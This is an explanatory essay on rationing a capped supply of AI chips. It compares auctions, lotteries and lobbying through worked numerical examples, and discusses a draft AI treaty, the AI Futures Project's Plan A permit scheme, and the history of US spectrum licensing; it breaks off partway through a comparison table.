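# Rationing a Capped Supply of AI Chips: Auctions, Historical Shares, Queues and Price Ceilings

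## What a cap on AI chips leaves to be decided

An accelerator, or AI chip, is a processor built for training and running AI models. Nvidia's data-centre graphics processors are the best known. A cap on accelerators would set a binding limit on how many chips, or how much total computing power, manufacturers may produce in a given period. No such cap is in force as of December 2026. The idea comes mainly from people who want to slow the development of advanced AI and think chips are the input that governments could most easily count.

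A cap on AI chips limits how many are made but doesn't determine who gets them. Suppose governments agree that the world will make one million accelerators next year, while buyers want two million at the price they paid last year. At that price, half the demand will go unmet, and someone has to decide which buyers get chips. A government could sell the right to buy, or give it away according to past purchases. If governments do nothing, the chipmaker's sales staff will decide. These methods differ in which buyers get the chips and who receives the gain from scarcity, and some destroy a good part of that gain.

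### From design to data centre

AI chip production runs through a chain of firms, most of which do only one job. The chain starts with a designer. Nvidia designs the vast majority of AI chips, according to *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025). This draft treaty with commentary comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a research group that favours a long halt to the most advanced AI development. AMD sells a competing line, and Google designs its own accelerators, TPUs, which it runs in its own data centres and rents to customers. These companies send their designs to a foundry, a factory that makes chips to other firms' designs. For the most advanced processors, the foundry is nearly always TSMC in Taiwan, which has around 90 percent of the market.

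Memory makers (SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron) supply high-bandwidth memory, stacks of memory chips that sit beside the processor and feed it data. Packaging joins the processor and memory in one module. Server builders such as Foxconn and Dell then mount the modules in racks with networking and cooling. Many of the racks go to hyperscalers, very large cloud companies such as Microsoft and Amazon, or to neoclouds, newer firms such as CoreWeave that mainly rent out accelerators. AI developers are at the end of the supply chain. OpenAI and Anthropic rent much of their computing from cloud companies, while Google designs chips, runs a cloud and develops AI.

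The overlap complicates any rationing rule. A rule that favours buyers largely favours cloud companies, and a developer without a data centre then gets whatever those companies are willing to rent out. Google could meet its own needs first without joining a queue.

Some steps in the supply chain also depend on very few plants or companies. Most AI chips are made with versions of TSMC's five-nanometre process, which Scher and colleagues think only two or three plants support. A single company, ASML, makes the extreme-ultraviolet lithography machines that advanced processors require, and two or three companies dominate high-bandwidth memory. The draft's commentary notes that China's emerging domestic supply chain already produces some notable AI chips. A cap that excluded those factories would limit only the chips made elsewhere.

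This narrowness is one of four reasons that *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) gives for regulating AI through its hardware. The others are that large clusters of chips are easy to detect, a government can physically keep a chip from someone, and computing power is easy to measure. Data and algorithms, which anyone can copy, have none of these advantages. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) makes much the same case, and adds that the computing power used to train frontier models had doubled roughly every six months for a decade. Sastry and colleagues also write that control of hardware would let a government influence which AI systems get built, when, and by whom, a power they call "allocation". A cap mostly determines when systems get built, and the rationing rule largely determines who builds them.

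### What the cap would count, and where

The simplest cap limits the number of chips, but it is easy to game by making each chip more powerful. If next year's accelerator does twice the work of this year's, a limit of one million chips lets the computing power produced each year double. Designers would push hard to make bigger chips, since a big chip would count the same as a small one. It is also unclear what counts as one chip, because Nvidia's Blackwell accelerators already put two large pieces of silicon in one package.

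Counting computing power closes that gap but needs a unit. Scher and colleagues use the H100-equivalent, the capacity of one Nvidia H100, which performs 989 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers. Many chips run faster on shorter numbers, so the draft gives a second measure, total processing performance, which multiplies operations per second by the length of the numbers in bits. The H100 scores 989 × 16 = 15,824. A chip that performed 1,978 trillion operations a second on 8-bit numbers would also score 15,824, so a designer could not raise or lower the count by changing the number format.

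Memory also matters, though Scher and colleagues consider it less important than operations per second. They would have inspectors monitor any cluster of chips with more than 16 H100-equivalents of computing capacity or more than 1,280 gigabytes of memory, the amount that 16 H100s carry. If a production cap limited only operations per second, designers would have an incentive to add memory to each chip and sell it for more.

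Neither way of counting covers chips already in data centres. AI chips typically last only a few years, so a cap mainly slows growth in its first year and later limits how many worn-out chips owners can replace. In the meantime it makes existing chips more valuable, so a cloud provider with a large stock would profit from the cap even if it never received another chip.

Regulators could apply the cap at almost any link in the supply chain. They could limit the accelerators that TSMC fabricates, the high-bandwidth memory that its makers ship, the chips that each designer sells, or the chips that each cloud provider installs. Total output might be the same in every case, but the choice determines who first holds the scarce supply or the permits for it, where a permit is the right to make or buy one unit of the capped output. If regulators limit only the foundry, TSMC can charge Nvidia, AMD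 and Google more per chip. If they give each designer a quota, the designers can charge cloud providers more. If they give purchase permits to cloud providers, the providers hold something that others would pay for.

The final price of accelerators could depend on which link of the supply chain is capped, because one or two firms dominate several of the links. How TSMC and Nvidia, for example, would split the extra profit created by the cap would depend on bargaining whose result is hard to predict. If many firms competed at every link, the final price would be about the same wherever the limit fell, much as a sales tax costs shoppers the same whether the shop or the customer pays it to the government.

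### The draft treaty and the politics of 2026

The agreement that Scher and colleagues drafted in November 2025 would join countries in a coalition led by the United States and China. Its main rule would ban training any new model with more than 10^24 operations, slightly below what the near-frontier models of 2025 had used. So that compliance could be verified, each member country would have 120 days to bring every cluster above 16 H100-equivalents, hardware worth about $500,000 in 2025, into declared and monitored facilities. Owners would keep their chips, and large data centres could stay where they are and remain privately owned, but the owner of a smaller cluster might have to move it into a bigger facility and use it remotely.

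Under Article VI, a technical body would track each new chip from fabrication to installation, and production would stop at any plant where tracking was not feasible. Sales within and between member countries would be presumed approved, and sales to anyone else presumed denied. The article's seventh paragraph allows the Executive Council, whose first members are the United States and China, to limit total annual production of AI chips. The aim is to stop a country from stockpiling chips and then withdrawing. The limit should still let owners replace aging chips and leave room for "modest expansion for approved applications".

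The draft allows the council to impose a cap, but either country could block one because the council acts only by consensus. Neither Article V, on existing chips, nor Article VI has a rule for choosing among buyers. The presumption of approval shuts out non-members but doesn't settle which of two American cloud companies gets a chip they both want. By default the seller, usually Nvidia, would choose. The phrase about replacement concerns the size of the limit and is hard to read as an allocation rule, though a company with 100,000 worn-out accelerators could argue that it is entitled to the replacements.

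A treaty that also bans large training runs would remove one of the main reasons for buying accelerators, so demand for chips would be weaker than under a production limit alone. How scarce chips are would then depend on how much computing people want for running the models that remain legal.

Scher and colleagues wrote that the political will for their agreement did not yet exist. The AI Futures Project's Plan A faces the same obstacle. A commenter on the LessWrong post *5 Plan A scenarios* describes the plan as one in which the United States cooperates with China to slow AI down.

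Calls for an AI slowdown became a central issue in American politics in September 2026, though they were not about chip output. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Dario Amodei (2026), who runs the leading AI developer Anthropic, argued that companies must improve their models more slowly. He proposed placing outside evaluators in each company, then coordinating among companies in democratic countries, and then coordinating with authoritarian governments as far as possible. He stressed that pacing does not mean halting. *Trump rejects AI slowdown days after CEOs called for it* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of xAI agreed. In July, 1,134 employees of AI labs had signed a letter asking the government to build the means to pace development.

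President Trump rejected the proposed slowdown within two days. He told reporters in Ireland that the United States was ahead of China, that he wanted to keep it there, and that "whoever wins with AI wins". The next day he again dismissed the push for stronger guardrails, saying that all the country needs is a "SMART PRESIDENT", according to CBS News' *Trump dismisses push for AI regulation despite warnings from tech leaders*. Congress offered no alternative because it was divided and inactive on AI regulation, according to Garekar (2026) in *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown*. *The case for an AI speed limit collapsed in a weekend* (Hsiao, 2026) noted that even the slowdown's proposer conceded that a verifiable limit between the United States and China might be unachievable.

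The measures that followed were milder. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, reported that six AI firms and the president signed a voluntary accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight at the end of September. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." In November, Trump and Xi Jinping agreed in Shenzhen that humans should stay in charge of major military decisions involving AI, but Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, reported no explanation of how this would work. The same month, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, proposed legal speed limits on AI that improves itself. He called a pause in AI development infeasible and undesirable, and backed continued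 export controls, which restrict where chips go but not how many TSMC makes.

A production cap therefore goes further than anything that governments, or the companies asking for restraint, have proposed. Evidence about how to ration chips under a cap has to come from other markets and from the shortages that Nvidia has managed without a cap since 2023.

### An example with invented numbers

Suppose that one company sells all the world's accelerators, that every chip is identical (so that counting chips and counting computing power come to the same thing), and that each costs $10,000 to make. Buyers' demand for a year follows a straight line:

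P = $50,000 − $0.01 × Q

Here Q is the number of chips sold and P is the price at which buyers want exactly that number. The most eager buyer would pay almost $50,000 for a chip, and each additional 100,000 chips sold lowers the price by $1,000. These figures are illustrative, but their scale is realistic, since $500,000 for 16 H100s is about $31,000 each.

With no cap, the seller picks the price that maximizes its profit, which is the margin on each chip times the number sold, or (P − $10,000) × Q. Profit peaks at $40 billion, when the seller sells 2 million chips at $30,000 each, a margin of $20,000 per chip. Selling 100,000 more would force the price down to $29,000, and selling 100,000 fewer would raise it to $31,000. Either change would reduce profit to $39.9 billion.

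Now governments cap output at 1 million chips. The clearing price is the price at which buyers want exactly that many chips, which under the formula is $50,000 − $10,000 = $40,000. Each chip can now sell for $10,000 more than before, solely because of the cap. This extra gain is called the scarcity rent, and it totals $10 billion across the million chips.

At the clearing price, the seller's margin is $30,000 per chip, but only $10,000 of that is scarcity rent, because the seller's market power already gave it a $20,000 margin without the cap. If competition among many sellers had pushed the uncapped price down to the $10,000 cost, they would have sold 4 million chips, and a cap of 1 million would have created a scarcity rent of $30,000 per chip. The real market lies between these cases, with Nvidia dominant and Google and AMD behind it, so any estimate of the rent from a real cap depends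 on what prices would have been without one.

In the example, the cap lowers the seller's earnings even if it raises the chip price by a third. If the seller charges $40,000 and keeps the entire scarcity rent, it earns $30,000 on each of 1 million chips, or $30 billion, down from $40 billion before the cap. If selling fewer chips had been more profitable, it would already have done so. A dominant vendor therefore has reason to oppose a cap. Once a cap exists, the vendor also has reason to care how governments ration the chips, because $10 billion of its earnings depends on the method.

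Measured by what buyers would pay, the chips do the most good if they go to the buyers who value them most. Those buyers value a chip at $40,000 to $50,000, or $45,000 on average, so the million chips are worth $45 billion to them. The second million, which the cap prevents from being made, would have been worth $35 billion and cost $10 billion. The cap itself therefore costs $25 billion, which no rationing rule can recover and which has to be weighed against whatever safety the cap provides.

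A rationing rule can lose more value. Suppose the seller keeps its list price, the price it quotes to customers, at $30,000. Buyers want 2 million chips at that price, but there are only 1 million. If the seller allocates the chips by lottery and forbids resale, the winners are a random half of everyone willing to pay $30,000 or more. They value a chip at $40,000 on average, so the chips are worth $40 billion to them, compared with $45 billion to the buyers who value them most. The $5 billion difference is the misallocation loss, the value lost when chips go to buyers who value them less than others who went without. A rule that gave all the chips to the half with the lower valuations would lose $10 billion.

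Or suppose the seller favours whichever customers press hardest. Buyers then hire lobbyists, order chips they do not need, and build data centres early to look ready. Each will spend up to the difference between what a chip is worth to them and its list price. As the effort required rises, buyers who value chips less drop out, until at $10,000 of effort per chip the remaining buyers want exactly a million chips. The chips go to the buyers who value them most, as they would have at a price of $40,000, but the $10 billion of scarcity rent has been spent on effort that produces nothing. Economists call this rent dissipation. When a buyer pays a seller or a government instead, the recipient can spend the money again.

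For any method of rationing, we therefore need to ask who gets the chips, who gets the scarcity rent, and how much is wasted through misallocation or dissipation. The rent could go to the seller, to a government that sells permits, to a firm that received permits free, or to buyers who pay less than the clearing price. The sums for the three cases just described are as follows, in billions of dollars. Manufacturing cost is $10 billion in each case.

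| How the million chips are sold | Worth to the buyers who get them | Seller's profit | Buyers' net gain | Misallocation loss | Rent dissipated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the clearing price of $40,000 | 45 | 30 | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| At $30,000, by lottery | 40 | 20 | 10 | 5 | 0 |
| At $30,000, to those who press hardest | 45 | 20 | 5 | 0 | 10 |

The lottery gives its winners a $10 billion discount, but misallocation cancels half of that gain, so buyers as a group end up only $5 billion better off than at the clearing price. When buyers compete by pressing the seller, the effort uses up the whole discount and leaves them no better off. Actual methods tend to involve both kinds of waste, since the firms best at pressing a seller are not always those with the best use for a chip.

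The example makes two simplifications that matter particularly for AI chips. First, it measures a chip's worth by what a buyer is willing to pay, which depends on the buyer's budget as well as the usefulness of the work. A university laboratory may bid little for a chip that would do a great deal of good, and a developer racing to build the systems that a cap is meant to delay may bid the most. Second, it treats each buyer's valuation as fixed. AI developers compete with one another, so a chip may be worth more to one of them because a rival would otherwise have it. Part of the $45 billion would then be one company's gain at another's expense.

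## Selling the capped output by auction

In an auction, buyers compete for scarce chips with money instead of lobbying or waiting. If a government auctioned permits for the million accelerators in the example, the companies with the most profitable uses would outbid the others, and the scarcity rent could go to the public instead of the chipmaker. Whether it does depends largely on which companies need the permits and whether the chipmaker can change its prices.

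### From the lot to the payment

The government first defines the lot, which is what a winning bidder receives. As with the cap, an H100-equivalent of computing power is a safer unit than a chip. The definition also needs a lower limit, or phone makers would have to bid. *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*, a post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, gives an idea of where that limit could fall. It prices an H100 at $40,000, far above the cost of any consumer device, and argues that hundreds of small chips are a poor substitute because of communication delays between them and limits on memory.

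A permit also needs an expiry date. If permits never lapsed, a company could save them for several years and then build a huge number of chips at once, which a yearly cap is supposed to prevent. Selling permits in small lots keeps small bidders in the sale. A lot of 1,000 permits at $10,000 each costs $10 million, more than most university laboratories could pay.

The auction could also sell something other than chips. *AI Cap-and-Trade* (2026) proposes cutting emissions with tradable allowances for the computations that companies perform when they deploy AI models. It predicts that academics and smaller companies would benefit because efficiency would be worth money. These allowances would cover chips already in data centres, which a production cap misses. But inspectors would have to meter the computation in every data centre, whereas they would need to check a permit to make or buy a chip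 only once.

Next, the government decides whether the designer, the foundry or the buyer must hold a permit. It sets a reserve price, which is the lowest price it will accept, and takes bids. The auction clears when the winning bids add up to the number of permits on sale. Ideally, the government collects a deposit before the bidding and full payment before it issues any permits. If winners could back out without losing money, companies would bid high, wait to see how chip prices moved, and pay only if the permits turned out to be a bargain.

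### What the format asks of bidders

Suppose a government has four permits to sell and six companies want one each. A permit is worth $18,000 to one company and $16,000, $14,000, $12,000, $10,000 and $7,000 to the others.

In a sealed uniform-price auction, each company submits a bid without seeing the other bids. The four highest bidders win, and all pay the same price, which may be either the lowest winning bid or the highest losing bid. If the price is the highest losing bid and every company bids what a permit is worth to it, each winner pays $10,000 and the government collects $40,000.

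Under this rule, a company that wants only one permit can't do better than bid its true valuation, because its bid affects whether it wins but not what it pays. If the company with the $14,000 valuation bid $9,000, it would lose a permit it could have had for $10,000. If the company with the $10,000 valuation bid $13,000, it would win a permit but pay $12,000 for it.

In a pay-as-bid auction, the bids are also sealed, but each winner pays its own bid. With the same bids, the government would collect $60,000. But a company that bids its full valuation gains nothing by winning, so each company instead tries to guess the highest losing bid and bid slightly above it. If they all guess well, the winners bid just over $10,000 and the government again collects about $40,000.

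When companies guess badly, a permit can go to one that values it less. If the company with the $16,000 valuation bids only $9,000, the one with the $10,000 valuation can win by bidding $9,500, which wastes $6,000 of value. Guessing well takes staff and market data, and a hyperscaler that buys chips all year has more of both than a start-up that buys them once.

In an ascending clock auction, which is held in the open, the auctioneer announces a price, bidders say how many permits they want, and the price rises until they want no more than are on sale. In the example, six companies bid at a price of zero, five remain once the price passes $7,000, and four remain at $10,000, where the auction ends. Each company only has to decide, at each price, whether it still wants a permit, so it doesn't have to guess the final price.

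Bidders in a clock auction also learn from one another. A chip's earnings depend on future demand for AI, which nobody knows well, so the winners of a sealed auction tend to be the companies with the most optimistic forecasts. Economists call this the winner's curse. In a clock auction, a company that sees its competitors dropping out at $8,000 can reconsider. The usual rules forbid bidders from asking for more permits as the price rises, so that they can't hide their interest until the end. The drawback is that large bidders can see when a rival has reduced its demand and respond by reducing their own.

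### Why the permit holder matters

In the earlier example, a single seller lists chips at $30,000 and output is capped at a million. Suppose buyers need a permit for each chip. They would want 2 million permits if permits were free, 1.5 million at $5,000 each, and exactly 1 million at $10,000. An auction of a million permits would therefore clear at $10,000 and raise $10 billion, the whole scarcity rent.

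This works only if the chip seller keeps its price at $30,000. A buyer needs both a chip and a permit, and a million buyers will pay $40,000 or more for the two together. If the seller raises its price to $40,000 before the auction, there are exactly as many willing buyers as permits. Nobody has to outbid anyone, so the permits sell for nothing and the chip seller collects the $10 billion.

Holding the auction first doesn't solve the problem. Suppose that buyers pay $10,000 for each permit and the seller then announces a price of $40,000 per chip. Buyers can't recover the permit money, and every permit holder still values a chip at $40,000 or more, so they all buy. They have then paid a total of $50,000 per chip for chips worth $45,000 to them on average. Bidders who foresee this will offer nothing for the permits. The seller has no reason to charge more than $40,000, because at $41,000 it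 would sell 900,000 chips and earn $27.9 billion instead of $30 billion.

The economist Kala Krishna analysed the same problem in import quotas, where a government auctions licences to import a limited quantity of foreign goods. *The Case of the Vanishing Revenues* (Krishna 1990) showed that the licences never raise money if the goods come from a monopolist and traders cannot move them between countries. Even if traders can, the licences raise nothing as long as the quota is fairly close to what the country would import without one. Revenue estimates that assume competition are therefore too high. Krishna's earlier paper, also called *The Case of the Vanishing Revenues* (1988), found that when the goods come from a few foreign sellers, licences raise money only if the quota is quite restrictive.

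A worldwide cap on AI chips would resemble the case without trade between countries, because Nvidia would have no uncapped market to consider. If only some countries joined and Nvidia had to charge roughly the same price everywhere, it would lose customers outside the group by raising its price. It might therefore limit the increase, and a tight cap could then leave some of the rent for the government.

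Evidence from real licence auctions also suggests that winning bids may be an unreliable measure of the rent. New Zealand auctioned import licences in the 1980s, and McAfee, Takacs and Vincent (1999), in *Tariffying auctions*, studied whether the auction prices could be used to estimate the tariff that would restrict imports as much as the quotas did. They tested their model against the prices at which licence holders resold their licences. The model's predictions failed, which suggests that either the auction prices understated the restriction or the resale prices overstated it.

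A government could instead require designers to hold permits to make chips, and auction the permits. A designer can't escape this kind of auction by raising its chip price, because a permit is worth more when chips sell for more. Suppose many equally good designers compete for one million permits, and each chip sells for $40,000 and costs $10,000 to make. The designers bid up to $30,000 for a permit, so the government collects $30 billion and they make no profit. If only one designer bids, though, it gets every permit at the reserve price. With no reserve price, it pays nothing for the permits and makes a $30 billion profit.

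### A market led by Nvidia

Nvidia's competitors are weaker than it is. Suppose that several of them can make chips at the same $10,000 cost, but that every buyer values their chips at $15,000 less than Nvidia's, perhaps because the buyer's software runs better on Nvidia's. If Nvidia's chips sell for $40,000, a rival's sell for $25,000, so rivals bid up to $15,000 for a permit. Nvidia bids slightly more, wins all one million permits, and keeps about $15,000 of its $30,000 margin on each chip. Its rivals make no chips that year, which could make it harder for them to catch up.

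So the revenue depends on how good the runner-up's chips are. If AMD's and Google's chips were nearly as good as Nvidia's, a government could collect most of the $30 billion. The calculation also assumes that the rivals bid against one another as hard as they can, but with only two or three companies bidding, they might not.

The difficulty remains if the permits are sold elsewhere in the supply chain. In an auction of permits to fabricate advanced chips, TSMC would have little competition, although Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) also names Intel and China's SMIC among the few possible manufacturers. Cloud companies and AI developers are more numerous, but Nvidia can raise its chip price until they would bid almost nothing for permits. A company with an alternative, such as Google with its own TPUs, might negotiate a discount from Nvidia and could then afford to bid more for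 a permit than a neocloud that depends on Nvidia and has less bargaining power.

The government's best tool may be the reserve price. Suppose that buyers need permits, there is one seller, and the government refuses to sell a permit for less than $20,000. If the seller keeps charging $30,000, a chip and a permit cost $50,000 together and nobody buys. To sell a million chips, the seller has to cut its price to $20,000. It then makes a profit of $10 billion, and the government collects $20 billion. If the seller charged $21,000, it would sell 100,000 fewer chips and its profit would fall to $9.9 billion. The government would collect the same amount if the seller, rather than the buyers, had to hold the permits.

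With one seller, a reserve price is effectively a tax on each chip, and the bidding adds nothing. The right reserve is hard to set. If the government set it at $25,000, the seller would do best by making only 750,000 chips, and revenue would fall to $18.75 billion. Buyers would object to losing the other 250,000 chips, though supporters of the cap might not. To set the reserve well, the government needs to know demand and production costs, and Nvidia knows both better than any regulator. Nvidia could also keep its price high and wait, betting that politicians would lower the reserve before they let data centres go without chips.

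The table gives the results in billions of dollars. In every case, a million buyers each pay a total of $40,000 per chip, and manufacturing costs $10 billion.

| Who needs the permit | Market and price | Government revenue | Profit of the seller or designers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buyers | One seller keeps its price at $30,000 | 10 | 20 |
| Buyers | One seller raises its price to $40,000 | 0 | 30 |
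| Designers | Many equal designers | 30 | 0 |
| Designers | A leader whose chips are worth $15,000 more | 15 | 15 |
| Designers | One designer, no reserve price | 0 | 30 |
| Buyers or designers | One seller, reserve price of $20,000 | 20 | 10 |

### Bidding for less to pay less

The uniform-price auction worked well for companies that each wanted one permit, but hyperscalers want hundreds of thousands. A large buyer can save money by asking for fewer permits than it wants, which economists call demand reduction.

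The smallest example has two lots and two bidders. Company A values each lot at 45, while company B wants only one lot and values it at 40. The price of each lot is the highest losing bid. If A bids 45 for each lot, it wins both, B's losing bid of 40 sets the price, and A gains 5 per lot, or 10 in all. If A bids for only one lot, each company wins one. There is no losing bid, so the price is zero and A gains 45.

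A therefore bids for one lot. The government's revenue drops from 80 to nothing. The lots are worth 85 to their holders instead of 90, because B has a lot that is worth 5 more to A. A can do this without colluding with B, as long as it knows roughly what B will bid.

A clock auction can end the same way. If A and B each ask for one lot at the opening price, the price never rises. A pay-as-bid auction makes this outcome harder to sustain, because B pays what it bids. If B bids close to zero, A can bid slightly more and win both lots cheaply. B would have to bid at least 22.5 for A to settle for one lot, whereas in the uniform-price auction B can bid 40 and pay nothing. A reserve price helps in any format, but it has to be high. In the uniform-price auction, A still prefers a single lot at any reserve below 35.

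The incentive is weaker when there are many bidders, but it doesn't disappear. In the auction of a million permits to buy, suppose one hyperscaler accounts for 40 percent of demand at every price and the seller keeps its price at $30,000. If the hyperscaler bids honestly, it gets 400,000 permits at $10,000 each. If it asks for only 300,000, the other buyers take the remaining 700,000 and the permit price falls to about $8,330. The hyperscaler saves $500 million on the permits it still buys and forgoes a net gain of $125 million on the 100,000 chips it gives up, so it is $375 million better off. Government revenue falls from $10 billion to $8.3 billion, and $208 million in value is lost because those 100,000 chips go to buyers who value them less.

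A hyperscaler might still bid for everything it wants, or more, if it cared about keeping chips from a rival. Otherwise, a chip auction with a few very large buyers should raise less than one would expect from their valuations.

### Plan A

The most detailed proposal to auction chip permits is Plan A, which the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit that forecasts AI development, published in *AI 2040* in July 2026. Plan A is written as a year-by-year story, but the organisation calls it a recommendation and not a prediction. In it, the United States and China jointly control the supply of new chips, put nearly all chips in data centres that both can inspect, and delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040.

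The permit system begins when AI and robots start to transform the economy. The two countries and their partners confine industry that relies on AI to special economic zones, which they monitor. They also cap production of robots and computing hardware at what the text calls "only" fourfold growth a year. In 2032, the American cap is 80 million robots and 5 billion H100-equivalents, according to passages quoted in the LessWrong review *Plan A by AI 2040*. Companies get their share through cap-and-trade, in which the government sells permits to the highest bidder and their owners can trade them freely.

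Plan A's cap is much looser than the one in the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues, which would allow little more than the replacement of old chips. Plan A lets computing capacity grow enormously, and its cap binds only because demand grows even faster. Rodriguez and Cox, summarising an interview with Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project, say the cap is meant to limit growth to one doubling a year.

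Plan A would pay most of the permit fees to American adults as a "Citizen's Dividend". The scenario needs a payment like this because only 8 percent of Americans still have jobs by 2036 or 2037. Webull's *New Think Tank Forecast Sparks Jim Chanos' SpaceX Jab* puts the dividend at $45,000 a person in 2032, rising to $1 million by 2035. Scott Alexander, who contributed some of Plan A's text, writes on Astral Codex Ten that it starts at $25,000 in 2033 and reaches $1.6 million in 2035, after adjustment for a steep fall in prices.

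Most of that money could come from robot permits. The story prices a permit at around $200,000, so 80 million robots would bring in $16 trillion if each needed a new permit that year. Paying $45,000 to each of roughly 270 million American adults would take about $12 trillion. These sums are conceivable only because American output in Plan A grows by more than 80 percent a year from 2033. The LessWrong review largely endorses the plan but predicts slower growth of 30 to 60 percent. It also calls $200,000 too low for a permit, given how badly companies in the story want robots.

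The dividend would rise and fall with demand for permits. If robots and AI were less profitable than expected, companies might want fewer permits than the cap allowed, and the price would drop to the reserve price. Fewer people would then have lost their jobs to machines, so the need for a dividend would also shrink, though not necessarily at the same rate as the dividend.

Plan A's phrase "permits to build robots or compute" could describe a permit for a chip designer or one for a company that fits out a data centre. The difference matters because, as the example shows, if the data centre's owner needs the permit, a dominant chipmaker can raise its chip prices and leave little for the dividend.

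### The argument over scarcity rents

Séb Krier, who works at an AI company and formerly worked for the British government, objected to Plan A as a whole. He said it has a "cadre of elites" that decides which research to allow, caps computing and robotics, and "creates state-administered scarcity rents". He thought history and economics made the danger obvious. He worried more about the state than about powerful companies because he believes states were responsible for more of the worst past abuses. He also doubted that American output would grow by 50 percent in 2032, especially if permit revenue was supposed to pay every American $1 million a year by 2035.

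In *Our response to Séb Krier on Plan A*, the AI Futures Project denied proposing a central planner and argued that Plan A would spread power among more companies and countries. Regulators would ban only the most dangerous research, and the public could check the evidence because companies would have to publish their methods. The AI Futures Project also pointed out that the American president can already take control of a company under the Defense Production Act or block the release of a model with export controls. But it did not answer the point about scarcity rents. One of Plan A's authors came closer to answering it in the comments, where he called cap-and-trade "the maximally libertarian way to go about this regulation". He conceded that Plan A gives governments a larger role than they have now, and that this is a drawback for anyone who expects them to use it badly.

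Krier's phrase combines two complaints. The cap creates the scarcity rent whether or not a government sells permits, so the rent is a stronger argument against capping production than against auctioning what the cap allows. The author's defence of cap-and-trade also has some force here. An auction lets officials avoid judging which company deserves chips, although they still choose the size of the cap, the reserve price and who may bid.

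A stronger version of the objection is that a government that came to depend on permit revenue would have a reason to double a cap it had set for safety. With many competing designers, a cap of 1 million chips raises $30 billion. A cap of 1.5 million would raise $37.5 billion, and 2 million would raise $40 billion, the most that any cap could bring in. A profit-seeking monopolist would also choose to produce 2 million chips. Under Plan A, every adult who received the dividend would have the same reason as the government to want a higher cap. The LessWrong review predicts a partisan fight over the robot cap, with Democrats demanding a strict one to protect jobs and Republicans a loose one to create wealth. The dividend would give voters of both parties a direct stake in the outcome.

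In *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI*, Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka (2026) compare ways of sharing wealth, including Plan A's permits, in a world where AI does most or all of the work and income flows mainly to the owners of computers and robots. In their model, the permits are equivalent to a tax on computers and robots whose proceeds the state pays out equally to everyone. They see one practical advantage over an ordinary tax. A company can hide its profits or move them abroad, but it has to buy the permit before it builds anything, and inspectors in the special economic zones can check that it did.

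Growiec and colleagues find that the permits would reduce income inequality but leave ownership as concentrated as before, whether AI in their model automates some essential tasks or all of them. They prefer universal basic capital, which would give everyone a share of capital that they could not sell. One reason is that if a small group kept the capital and the state taxed its returns, the owners would have an incentive to evade the tax and to lobby for smaller payments to everyone else. This prediction is about taxes on capital, but it should apply to permit fees too, since owners could press for a lower reserve price.

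Their comparison with a tax holds only if the auction captures the rent, and they deliberately leave monopoly power unspecified in their model. In the example with one seller, a tax of $10,000 per chip raises $10 billion, while an auction of permits to buyers raises nothing if there is no reserve price and the seller charges $40,000. The AI Futures Project said in its reply to Krier that it expects Nvidia's large profits to continue under Plan A. Some of those profits could be money the plan relies on for the dividend.

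## What spectrum licences showed about auctions

The government controls radio frequencies and licenses companies to use them, so no private supplier can raise its price before the auction and take the scarcity rent, as Nvidia could with chips. Spectrum sales therefore can't show how much a chip auction would raise under a dominant chipmaker. They are better evidence of how quickly an auction assigns a scarce right and how it can go wrong. The United States is the most useful case because it gave licences away by two other methods before it auctioned them.

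### Hearings, lotteries and the first sales

In 1959 the economist Ronald Coase proposed that the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which licenses American broadcasters and phone companies, sell the right to use radio frequencies. He rejected the usual view that frequencies were too scarce to leave to the market, since land and labour are scarce too. He also argued that an agency has neither prices to guide it nor the knowledge each company has of its own business. Broadcasters were already selling their stations with the licences included, so a market existed, but the public wasn't the first seller. When Coase testified at the FCC, a commissioner began by asking, "Tell us, Professor, is this all a big joke?" (Hazlett, Porter and Smith, 2011, *Radio Spectrum and the Disruptive Clarity of Ronald Coase*).

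At the time, the FCC chose among rival applicants by comparative hearing. Lawyers and engineers for each applicant argued that their client would serve the public best, and officials picked a winner. The Congressional Budget Office reported in 1997 that, according to critics, the choice often rested on trivial differences or political favouritism. A hearing could take years. The winner got the licence free, so applicants had reason to spend heavily on lawyers and lobbying, like the chip buyers in the earlier example who press the seller hardest.

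In the early 1980s Congress allowed the FCC to award licences by lottery, reasoning that a draw would be quick and that any qualified applicant would do. But winners could resell their licences, so people with no interest in running a phone company applied. The FCC received nearly 400,000 applications for 1,468 cellular licences. Applicants had to pose as phone companies, so they bought engineering plans from consultants. Hazlett and colleagues estimated the waste at $500 million to $1 billion, or roughly $1,250 to $2,500 per application.

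The winners included a beauty salon owner and a group of dentists, according to RCR Wireless News, a trade publication. Phone companies sent buyers around the country to find the winners. One winner expected to sell his licence for $100,000 and met a buyer prepared to pay seven times that.

Resale moved licences to companies that would use them, but slowly. A carrier that wanted to cover the whole country had to assemble its network from hundreds of small areas, and nationwide networks took longer to develop than in Europe. Brokers' fees alone came to an estimated $190 million in 1991.

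By 1993 the lotteries were visibly failing and the government wanted money to reduce its deficit. Congress turned to auctions for these two reasons, according to an interview in the Technology Policy Institute's *Beauty Contests to Auctions Spectrum Series* (2024). New Zealand had already started selling licences in 1989. The FCC held its first sale in July 1994 and raised $617 million for ten paging licences, but mobile phones soon displaced pagers and the licences never became profitable.

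The table compares the three methods. The day counts are the FCC's averages from application to award, reported in RCR Wireless News' *Spectrum Auctions Work, FCC Tells Congress in 42-Page Report*. The FCC was defending its own programme, and the figures leave out the years buyers spent on resale after a lottery.

| Method | Average days to award | Who received the scarcity rent | Main waste |
|---|---|---|---|
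| Comparative hearing | 720 | The winning applicant | Lawyers and lobbying |
| Lottery | 412 | Lottery winners, often by resale | Mass applications, brokers, slow networks |
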